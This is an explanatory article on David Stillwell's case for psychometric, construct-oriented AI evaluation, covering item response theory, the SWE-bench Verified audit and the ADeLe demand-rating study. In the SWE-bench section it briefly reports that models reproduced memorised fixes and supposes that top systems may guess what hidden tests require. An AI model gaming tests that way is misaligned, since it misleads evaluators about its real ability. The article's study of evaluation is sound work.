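# David Stillwell on using psychometrics instead of benchmark scores to evaluate AI

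## What does Stillwell propose, and what do the psychometric terms mean?

Psychometrics is the science of psychological measurement. Psychometricians build tests of properties that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning ability or extraversion, and assess how far to trust the results. They call such a property a construct and infer it from what a person does on many tasks. AI developers mostly measure their systems with benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking procedure, and the benchmark score is the share of items a system gets right, often averaged over several benchmarks.

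David Stillwell is Professor of Computational Social Science at Cambridge Judge Business School, Academic Director of the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre and a co-author of the textbook *Modern Psychometrics*. In 2007 he began building myPersonality, a Facebook application that gave users real psychometric tests, according to the Psychometrics Centre's page *Dr David Stillwell*. He later used data from millions of consenting users to show that a computer can predict someone's personality as accurately as a spouse can, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's page *David Stillwell*.

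Stillwell and his co-authors want AI evaluators to work more as psychologists do. In what they call construct-oriented evaluation, an evaluator identifies the constructs behind a system's performance, builds tests of them, and then checks that the tests measure what they should. The proposal appeared in a 2023 preprint, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues), and a revised version appeared in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. Stillwell, the fourth of seven authors, was one of six who conceived the idea and worked out the structure, while Xiting Wang and Liming Jiang drafted the early versions. The paper offers an argument and a framework but no new experiment. Another co-author, Xing Xie of Microsoft Research, agreed on the company's podcast *Abstracts* (2023) that it is a "vision paper", the outcome of a workshop in February 2023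 and months of discussion.

In the 2000s, researchers in "Psychometric AI" wrote programs to pass human tests. François Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the developers were solving the problems, rather than any AI. He saw more promise in José Hernández-Orallo's "Universal Psychometrics", which extends measurement to any intelligent system, including animals. Hernández-Orallo also co-authored the 2023 preprint. Outside the Cambridge group, Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports on a workshop on ways to assess the capabilities behind a system's test performance.

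### Three charges against benchmarks

General-purpose systems get requests that no test author could list in advance, such as a user asking ChatGPT for a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play. Wang and colleagues doubt that adding more tasks helps. BIG-Bench has over 200 tasks, including some on biology and medicine, but an evaluator can't tell from them how well a system would do as a general medical assistant. Wang and colleagues propose measuring what many tasks have in common, such as spatial reasoning. They concede that an evaluator who wants a program to drive a car safely should test its driving, as examiners do with people. But a test of spatial reasoning is more useful for predicting how a system will handle an unfamiliar place, a rotated shape and an engineering blueprint.

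Stillwell made this point about medical AI in Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025). "Who knows what the next patient will bring in", he said, adding that benchmarks may not help predict whether an AI doctor could deal with a new situation.

The evidence for this first criticism is uneven. It is plausible that benchmark scores carry over badly to new tasks, and the coding case below supports this. Wang and colleagues base their claim that constructs carry over better on research on people, in whom cognitive ability and self-esteem predict academic grades, and personality predicts job satisfaction and health. They also say that one could "confidently predict" a system's performance as a medical assistant from its communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, without testing it on specific medical tasks, but this was a conjecture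 in 2023.

Their second criticism is that a benchmark score doesn't show why a system fails. Two systems may both score 80%, one because it loses track of long questions and the other because it cannot do arithmetic. Psychologists explain people's performance with theories such as Cattell-Horn-Carroll, in which a small number of abilities account for much of the difference between individuals on cognitive tasks. These abilities include fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge). Wang and colleagues expect that a similarly short list of abilities will work for AI. Such explanations risk being circular. Saying that a system failed the reasoning items because it is weak at reasoning explains something only if the measure of reasoning comes from other items and the evaluator could have predicted the failure from it.

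The final complaint concerns the quality of the tests. Scores shift with the wording of a prompt, and often nobody has established which ability a high score reflects. Later work supports this complaint. In Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, researchers report that they reviewed more than 400 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found that the vast majority departed from best practice in at least one of five areas. Because a single lapse was enough to count, the finding shows that benchmarks are checked unevenly, but not that most of them are worthless.

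### SWE-bench Verified, a worn-out benchmark

All three complaints apply to SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of AI programming. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it consists of 500 tasks, each taken from a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets the code and a description of the issue and must fix the fault. The fix is then checked with unit tests, which are small programs that test how the code behaves. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after three software developers had screened each task, and AI companies then repeatedly quoted their scores when they launched new systems.

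In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the unit tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description does not give, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Since the audit covered only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, 59.4% is not the fault rate of the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of its 500 tasks, or about one in six, are faulty.

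The auditors also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Every model they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

Scores kept rising despite the audit. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 97% as of 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models. That figure looks strange given the audit, because a system that fails only 15 of the 500 tasks must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged extremely difficult or impossible as written. Perhaps the newest models guess what the hidden tests require or remember the answers, or perhaps the engineers were too severe, but nobody can tell which from the score.

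*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, examines how well a pass predicts useful work. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review code changes (pull requests, or PRs) that the automatic grader had marked correct. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Only four people reviewed the changes, and their projects cover only 95 of the 500 tasks, but maintainers decide in practice what enters the code.

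OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

The episode supports Stillwell's complaint about benchmarks more than it supports his proposal to use psychometrics. OpenAI found the faulty tasks by having engineers read them. Psychometric statistics could have helped identify some of them, since an item that strong systems fail and weak systems pass is worth checking, but a programmer would still have to notice that a function name is missing from the instructions.

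### From naming a construct to validating its test

Wang and colleagues propose a three-stage remedy, using a general medical assistant as their running example. In the first stage, the evaluator identifies the constructs to measure, which for this assistant might include communication skills and clinical reasoning. One way is to start from theory and ask experts, for instance by the Delphi method, in which they give their judgements anonymously to avoid simply following the group. Experts might use it to agree on a definition of "confabulation", a term borrowed from psychology for AI systems' tendency to make things up.

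The other way is to start from data and use factor analysis, a statistical method that infers a few underlying dimensions from correlations among many test scores. If systems that summarise well also answer questions about a text well, however good or bad they are at arithmetic, factor analysis would put the first two tasks on one dimension and arithmetic on another. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers took the scores of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These account for 82% of the variance in performance, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

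There are two reasons to treat that striking figure with caution. First, the calculation only groups the tasks, and the researchers name the groups, so a factor labeled "reasoning" may include something other than reasoning. Second, 29 models is a small sample, and several may come from the same developer and resemble one another far more than people in a survey do. Xie conceded on the Microsoft Research podcast that AI has no consistent, defined population like those psychometricians use to check their tests.

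In the second stage, the evaluator writes items that depend on the chosen construct and as little else as possible. For example, a test of communication skills should not depend on spatial reasoning. Abstract items, such as a series of numbers to continue, avoid distractions from real-world settings. Simulated situations reintroduce some of those distractions but are closer to actual use. The evaluator must also choose a scoring method. Wang and colleagues favour item response theory, which is covered in its own section below.

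The third stage is validation, and most of the technical vocabulary belongs to it.

*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is across repetitions, items, raters or equivalent forms of a test. To check it, an evaluator can give a chatbot the same reasoning test twice, or see whether the systems that do well on the odd-numbered items also do well on the even-numbered ones. Two versions of the test should give similar results, and so should two people marking the same essays. Scores can also depend on the testing conditions. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled the tools, software environment and length limits it used for SWE-bench Verified and reran key models. Their scores improved significantly, although the models themselves had not changed.

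*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a benchmark of analogies, which has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability to reason by analogy. Evaluators can look for evidence of construct validity in correlations. Scores on a test of critical thinking should correlate with scores on a test of argumentation (convergent validity) and much less with scores on a test of spatial reasoning (discriminant validity). A test can be reliable and still lack construct validity, as with the unit tests that check for `get_annotation`, which reject the same correct repair every time.

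Wang and colleagues explain that prompts can reduce a test's reliability or its validity. Reliability suffers if rewording a question raises a system's score on some occasions and lowers it on others. If telling the system to play a certain role consistently raises its score, the prompt may have introduced a second construct that nobody meant to measure, which would make the test less valid. They admit that it is largely unknown which prompts have which effect.

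*Predictive validity* is how well a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. For example, chatbots that score higher on emotional understanding should get better reviews from users. If they don't, the score is of little practical interest, whatever it measures. METR in effect checked predictive validity in its exercise with the maintainers.

Comparing groups also requires *measurement invariance*, which means that a test must relate to its construct in the same way in every group. Suppose students and language models are given number-series problems, and some of the models were trained on the same problems. A score of 80% reflects reasoning in the students but an unknown mix of reasoning and memory in those models, so comparing the two averages means little. Wang and colleagues doubt for related reasons that tests written for people can simply be given to machines.

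Invariance can also fail on a single item. Psychometricians call it *differential item functioning* when test-takers of equal ability but from different groups differ in their success on an item. The OpenAI audit appears to contain an example. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. If two groups of systems were equally good at programming but only one had been trained on the release notes, that group would do better on this item. OpenAI did not test for differential item functioning. To do so, an evaluator would estimate each system's ability from the other items, then compare the two groups' success on this item among systems of equal ability.

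### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models giving the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In the simplest of them, the one-parameter model, difficulty is the only property of the item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale. When a system's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. That chance is about 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and about 27% if it is one unit below. The formula can also be inverted to estimate ability from results. If a system correctly answers a share p of items that all have the same known difficulty, its estimated ability is that difficulty plus ln(p / (1 − p)).

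Suppose Model A gets 70% on a set of easy items, all of difficulty −1. Its ability is −1 + ln(0.7/0.3), or about −0.15. Model B gets 50% on a set of hard items, all of difficulty +1. Its ability is 1 + ln(0.5/0.5), which is 1. On an item of difficulty 0, Model A's chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + exp(0.15)), or about 46%. Model B's is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, even though its raw score was lower.

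The example assumes that −1 and +1 are on the same scale, which the evaluator has to establish first. If a different group of systems takes each set and the sets share no items, a low average on the second set could mean that its items are harder or that the systems taking it are weaker. To tell which, the evaluator needs some items that appear in both sets or some systems that take both.

When all systems answer the same items, the one-parameter model ranks them exactly as their raw scores do, because its estimate of ability depends only on how many items a system got right. Wang and colleagues object that ordinary totals weight all items equally, although some are plainly harder. The one-parameter model does not meet this objection, since a correct answer to a hard item adds no more than a correct answer to an easy one. A two-parameter model multiplies the difference between ability and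 difficulty by the item's discrimination, which is high when success on the item sharply separates strong systems from weak ones. Items then carry different weights, but the weights depend on discrimination, not difficulty.

IRT does let evaluators compare results across different tests. They can replace items that have leaked into training data and keep the old scale, provided they link the old and new sets. This would be a real gain for a benchmark in the condition of SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators can also adapt the test to each system. Under the one-parameter model, an item that a system has an even chance of passing is nearly three times as informative about its ability as one it has a 90% chance of passing, so a computer that picks each item based on earlier answers needs fewer items. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for testing AI adaptively in this way instead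 of with fixed test sets.

Stillwell and his co-authors most want to predict how a system will perform on tasks it has never attempted. The formula isn't enough for this because it requires the new task's difficulty. Psychometricians usually estimate difficulty from earlier test-takers' answers, and a new task has none. The one-parameter model also includes only one ability, whereas a medical assistant needs several. Someone therefore has to judge from a task's content which abilities it demands and how much of each. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), the method of a *Nature* paper that Stillwell co-authored, uses such ratings, as Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes.

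## Do measured abilities predict AI performance better than benchmark scores?

### One factor, two or three

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and three colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, published the three-factor study of language models that Wang and colleagues cite. Later that year David Ilić ran a similar analysis and found a single general factor. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two components using principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis.

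These counts contradict each other less than they seem to. Three abilities can correlate strongly enough for a general factor to sit above them, and how many factors an analyst counts is partly a matter of convention. The larger problem is that the answer depends on which models the analyst includes, because factor analysis works on differences between test-takers. If half the models in a sample can do arithmetic, scores on arithmetic tests will vary and rise and fall together, and the analysis will find an arithmetic factor. If every model in a later sample can do arithmetic, all the scores will be close to 100%, leaving no differences to correlate, and the factor will disappear even though the ability has improved. An ability that every model lacks won't produce a factor either. The choice of tests matters too. In a technical note, the ADeLe Team, which wrote the *Nature* paper, points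 out that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

Standard item response theory has a similar weakness, because it estimates an item's difficulty from the answers of whichever systems took it. This does little harm with adults, whose abilities as a population hardly change from year to year, but AI developers replace the population of systems every few months. The team therefore rejects both methods for AI and fixes its scales in advance, in written rubrics. This is a change from 2023, when Wang and colleagues recommended both methods. Four of those seven authors, including Stillwell, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

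### Rating what each item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the *Nature* paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), lists Stillwell eighteenth among its 26 authors. The first preprint, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title on 9 March 2025, lists 25 authors, including his colleague Luning Sun but not Stillwell. His name appears in Zhou and colleagues' revision of 16 March. The first version already contained the method and the main results, so the study is more useful for testing the approach he advocates than for judging what he personally contributed.

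The team began with 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and "mind modelling" (working out what others believe or want). Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten simple additions marked as a single exercise have a high volume but require no more quantitative reasoning than one addition. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails, so a question with four options gets 75%.

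Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three sample items per level. The team tried to make the levels comparable across rubrics by basing them on how few people would answer correctly. At level 3, a group would need roughly 1,000 people for a 95% chance that at least one answers correctly, and at level 4 it would need roughly 10,000. For knowledge, the five levels above zero roughly correspond to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. A classic test of whether a child understands that someone else holds a false belief might be at level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

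The items came from 20 benchmarks comprising 63 tasks, mostly from papers at the main AI conferences of 2024. After removing items that seemed wrong, subjective or ambiguous, the team had 16,108. That was too many to rate by hand on 18 scales, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read the rubric and the item and reasoned step by step before giving a level. To check the results, five of the authors rated a sample of 900 items, three people to an item, and met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually accept 0.7. The human raters' agreement with each other had averaged 0.83 before they met. Both figures indicate good reliability, though outsiders might agree less than people who worked on the project.

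### An audit of the benchmarks

The ratings are useful even before anyone runs a model. For 14 of the 20 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared what the developers claim to measure with what the items demand, and gave each benchmark a percentage for construct validity. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%. Nine of the 14 scored 0%, including the sets drawn from the American SAT and LSAT admission tests.

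The team gives no formula, but every percentage equals the number of dimensions that a benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it claims to measure, does measure, or both. SciBench has five dimensions on its list, so 40% means that it both claims to measure and does measure two of them.

A zero is weaker evidence against a benchmark than it sounds. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues fault benchmarks both for demanding unadvertised abilities and for covering too narrow a range of levels on the advertised ones. A test made up only of moderately hard logic problems could therefore fail as a measure of logical reasoning. Someone also has to match the developers' claims to ADeLe's dimensions. Three of the nine zeros, MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA, test reasoning about time, which isn't one of those dimensions. All three come from a single collection, TimeBench,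 according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, and one of the other zeros, Data Analysis, rests on just 33 items. The audit does establish that many items demand more than the benchmark's label suggests. For example, the logic problems from the Chinese civil service examination also draw heavily on several other abilities.

### From success curves to ability profiles

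The team then ran 15 language models on all the items: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1. For each model and each dimension, they plotted the share of correct answers at each demand level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. Item response theory usually fits a curve to many test-takers' answers to one item, but here each curve was fitted to one model's answers to many items. The model's ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should get about half the items right at that level and more at lower ones.

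Unlike an average, this measure doesn't depend on how many items there are at each level. Llama-3.1-405B answers 62% of the items behind that curve correctly. If someone copied the level-5 items 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

The 18 abilities make up the model's profile. Knowledge scores mostly rise with model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering do better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and mind modelling, although only about 300 items involve mind modelling. The levels also help explain the long-running disagreement over whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one, so researchers who used different tests could reach opposite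 conclusions.

A profile is also supposed to explain individual failures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system that scores (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities and an item that demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the demands on three abilities but has only 2 on the second, where the item demands 4, so they predict that it will fail for lack of the second ability. This explanation isn't circular, because the ability scores come from other items and the demand scores come from a rubric.

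However, this explanation depends on an accurate profile, and the curves can understate a model's strengths. An item usually makes several demands at once. To isolate one dimension at a given level, the team discards items that place a higher demand on any other dimension, but keeps those that place an equal demand on another. For example, a model might reason well but know little mathematics. If 60 of 100 items at level 4 for logical reasoning also demand level-4 mathematical knowledge, the model might solve none of those 60 but 36 of the 40 that need little mathematics. Its success rate at level 4 would then be 36%, which would put its apparent reasoning ability below 4, even though it solves 90% of such problems when it has the knowledge. The more uneven a model's abilities are, the more this method will understate its strengths.

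In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues concede that their estimates depend on how the dimensions correlate in the battery, and may be badly calibrated when items mix several demands. A profile therefore still depends on the items, though not on which other models the team tested. If the battery contained more logic puzzles that involve no mathematics, the model in the example would get a higher reasoning score without having changed.

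Some of the 18 scores are also poorly supported. Models should succeed less often as a demand rises, but this relationship is weak for social-science knowledge, everyday knowledge and mind modelling, and for spatial reasoning success doesn't fall at all. The team attributes this to a shortage of suitable test items, which is plausible, but those scores deserve little trust until more items are available.

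### How well the predictions hold up

To predict success on single items, the team trained a separate random forest for each model. A random forest is an algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs here were the item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability. For comparison, the team trained two predictors on the item's wording. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other was a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model tested, compared with four seconds for the predictor based on demands.

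The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Microsoft reports the result as roughly 88% accuracy, apparently by turning an AUROC of 0.88 into a percentage, but AUROC and accuracy are different measures. GPT-4o answers 71% of the items correctly, so always predicting success would give 71% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

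The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. For "seen tasks", the team trained the predictor on other items from the same tasks. For the other two columns, they withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The figures for the two text-based predictors are from the preprint, and the rest are from the *Nature* supplement.

| What the predictor uses | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
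|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Item text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Item text, word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| 16 cognitive and knowledge ratings | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank items no better than the fine-tuned model does. They do better on new tasks, and the gap is larger on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings do slightly worse than chance. The demand ratings also give more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, these differ from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

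GPT-4o is the most predictable model. The ADeLe Team reports 0.882 for it on seen tasks and 0.851 on unseen ones. GPT-4o rated the items itself, but it also comes first when DeepSeek-V3 rates them. On unseen benchmarks, GPT-4o still reaches 0.826 in the preprint, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length, drops to 0.710 from 0.853 on seen tasks. Most of the strongest systems in use today are more like o1 than GPT-4o.

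### How much the constructs contribute

Three of the 19 inputs (atypicality, volume and unguessability) don't measure ability. With only these three, the predictor still reaches 0.742 on seen tasks, well above chance. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that success on popular benchmarks depends heavily on things their designers never meant to test.

The constructs still help prediction. Adding the 16 cognitive and knowledge ratings to atypicality, volume and unguessability raises the AUROC by about 0.10 in every column, whereas adding those three to the 16 raises it by less than 0.02. The 16 ratings therefore already contain most of the information the other three provide about an item. This lends some support to *Scales++* (2025), a method for choosing small subsets of benchmarks, which uses the same 16 ratings and leaves out atypicality and volume.

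The last row of the table is a harder test for the constructs. GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and a predictor used only that number. On unseen benchmarks it scored 0.699, slightly more than the fine-tuned Llama model and only 0.048 less than all 19 ratings. For two of the DeepSeek models it did marginally better than the 19. The detailed ratings clearly help on familiar tasks, where they lead by 0.109. But most of what carries over to a new benchmark seems to be the question's general difficulty, which is closer to Ilić's single factor than to 18 separate abilities. Six of the 19 inputs also do almost as well as all 19 on new benchmarks, at 0.742.

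The trained predictor learns directly from a model's record which demands go with failure, without using the ability profile. To predict from abilities, the team tried a formula that subtracts each demand from the corresponding ability and converts the difference into a probability with the logistic function from item response theory. It then averages the results together with a term for guessing. The best version reaches 0.757 across the battery, well below the random forest's 0.838, and its probabilities are off by about 11 percentage points, compared with 1 for the random forest.

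The example with four abilities shows one reason. The differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which the logistic function converts into probabilities of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, as the simple explanation assumes, the system has a 12% chance of success and the prediction of failure is right. But the formula averages the probabilities, so strengths can make up for a weakness. The geometric mean, leaving guessing aside, is 52%, and the variant that ranked items best gives 57%. A random forest can learn that one shortfall is enough to cause failure, but it uses hundreds of branching rules instead of the comparison of two profiles that makes ADeLe easy to understand.

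### The missing comparison with benchmark averages

The table of competing predictors does not include a plain benchmark average. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues dismiss it in passing because an average assigns every item the same chance of success and so has an AUROC of 0.5. That is true by definition, and it is a fair point against using an average to decide whether to trust a model with a particular question.

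Most people use averages for other purposes, such as choosing between two models or guessing how well one will do on a new kind of work. The authors accept that averages help somewhat in choosing a system. One could test whether demand ratings help more by withholding a benchmark, predicting each model's total score on it from the ratings and then from the model's scores on the other benchmarks, and seeing which prediction is closer. The predicted probabilities were accurate on unseen benchmarks, which suggests that the ratings would do well, but the authors do not report this comparison.

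Even for single items, the model's average score on the item's task is a stronger simple baseline, at least on seen tasks. Because models do much better on some tasks than on others, this average would rank items better than chance, but the published comparisons don't include it.

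## Do human constructs apply to machines?

The scores in an ADeLe profile are named after abilities from human psychology, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension. A predictor can rank items well even if those names are wrong, so good predictions don't show whether a model has those abilities.

### A pulse reading from a robot

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare a language model taking a human test to a robot arm wearing a heart-rate monitor. The monitor may display a number, but the number isn't a pulse, and a zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

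Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test, which is by choosing and weighting items using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Enjoying parties counts as a sign of extraversion because adults in that population who enjoy parties also tend to show other signs of it. Nobody knows in advance whether the same is true of language models. If it isn't, a model still gets an extraversion score, but the score doesn't predict its behaviour.

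The name of a human construct may not fit a model. Psychologists arrived at the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) by studying how people, who have bodies and social lives, differ from one another. Models may differ from one another in quite different ways. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues therefore call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as a measurement of the human trait without validating the test again for models.

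Ability tests face the same objection. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever he couldn't see the questioner's face. Mitchell's group tested whether OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models also reached correct answers in unintended ways, using grid puzzles built around simple concepts such as inside and outside. When they solved a puzzle, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. A stated rule may not be the one a model used, but the gap is a reason not to treat a correct answer as proof of the intended ability.

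### What Stillwell and his co-authors accept

Wang and colleagues made much of this argument themselves in 2023. They wanted to find the constructs in AI systems, "be they human-like or not", and expected evaluators to need new tests as well as adapted ones. They point out that reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire hardly affects people's answers but can substantially change a language model's. They also note that people who think quickly tend to have high ability, whereas small models typically run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

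They would also redefine emotional intelligence for AI, dropping awareness of one's own emotions and keeping the ability to recognise, understand and respond to other people's. This is sensible for a chatbot, but studies linking emotional intelligence to outcomes in people used the wider definition, so their findings don't automatically apply to the narrower one.

The two groups therefore agree that AI needs its own tests, but differ on where to look for constructs. Wang and colleagues consider the analogy with people one feasible starting point, while Sühr, Dorner and colleagues would start from how models actually vary. A human construct such as anxiety may be meaningless for a model.

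### One person or a population?

Psychometricians need to know whether 100 answers come from 100 people or from one person asked 100 times. This is unclear with a chatbot because it can play many roles. Wang and colleagues ask whether prompts that describe different characters create different persons, and whether a model is still the same person after fine-tuning.

They suggest comparing the variance in a model's scores with the variance in human scores. Scores vary little when one person retakes a test, but a lot between people. Suppose that on an extraversion scale the variance is 0.1 within a person and 0.6 between people. A model would count as one person if its scores had a variance of 0.08 across 100 paraphrased prompts, and as a population if they had a variance of 0.5 across 100 invented characters. They concede that nobody knows what variance is large enough, and propose the human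 figures as a reference.

A difficulty with this proposal is that the same model can look like a person when the evaluator paraphrases the prompts and like a population when the evaluator assigns it characters. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that without assigned characters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a higher randomness setting. The answers varied too little to analyse, so the researchers added 100 short character descriptions to create variance.

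Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, instead treat each model as one respondent and its repeated answers as repeated measurements. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or arousing a word is. On average, 32.1% of the variance came from judgements that the models shared. Another 16.9% came from how a particular model rated particular words, beyond any general tendency to give high or low ratings. A model's quirks on one scale were also easier to predict from its own quirks on the other scales than from those of other models. Models therefore have stable, measurable individual differences, but it remains open whether these predict how the models behave in use.

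### What a test of invariance would take

Whether a questionnaire relates to its construct in the same way in people and models is a question of measurement invariance. The usual statistical model for a questionnaire item is:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

Comparing people with machines on a trait requires a large sample of people and a large sample of models or simulated characters. Researchers first check that the items group into the same factors in both samples, then that the loadings (how strongly each item reflects the trait) are equal, and then that the intercepts are equal. Without equal intercepts, the averages aren't comparable, because one group might agree more with an item at every level of the trait. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) goes through these steps, but compares simulated men with simulated women.

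To compare models with people, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, under each of their 100 characters. The items form five clear groups in people's answers, but they did not in any of the models' answers. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is acceptable, a version of the five-group structure with three sub-traits per trait reached 0.90 for people and at most 0.61 for the models. Because the models failed at this first step, the researchers could not compare loadings and intercepts. The result is strong evidence against invariance for those three models, all now old, although the human data also fell short of 0.95.

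For ability tests, the corresponding check is for differential item functioning. It matches people and models on ability using items that must work alike in both groups, which is hard to guarantee. If training data had made every item easier for models by the same amount, the check would not detect it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) warns that items may also behave differently across subgroups of language models.

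The available evidence on ability items is indirect. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) places people and question-answering systems on one item response scale. The simplest form of that model assumes that each question has the same difficulty for both groups, which a test of differential item functioning would check. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) gives reason to doubt this assumption. Models preserve much of the human ordering of items from easy to hard, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

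### Personality scales in models

The argument for applying human constructs to language models is that the models learn from human writing. In *AI Psychometrics* (2024), Pellert, Lechner and colleagues assume that this writing contains traces of its authors' personalities and values, and that models acquire traits from it, "metaphorically speaking". *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), whose co-authors include Stillwell's colleague Luning Sun, tested 18 models with two personality questionnaires and 11 related measures, and reported reliable and valid scores for some models under specific prompts. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models answered as particular people, and items such as "Is talkative" and "Is reserved" fell into the expected Big Five groups.

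These findings are good evidence that a model can play a person consistently, but weaker evidence that it has a personality of its own. Models also imitate people imperfectly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with real respondents to Lithuanian surveys in organisational psychology. The models got the direction of the relationships between variables right, but their simulated respondents were too coherent and too alike. The best model scored 0.81 on an index of similarity to the human data, while a statistical formula that used no language model scored 0.82.

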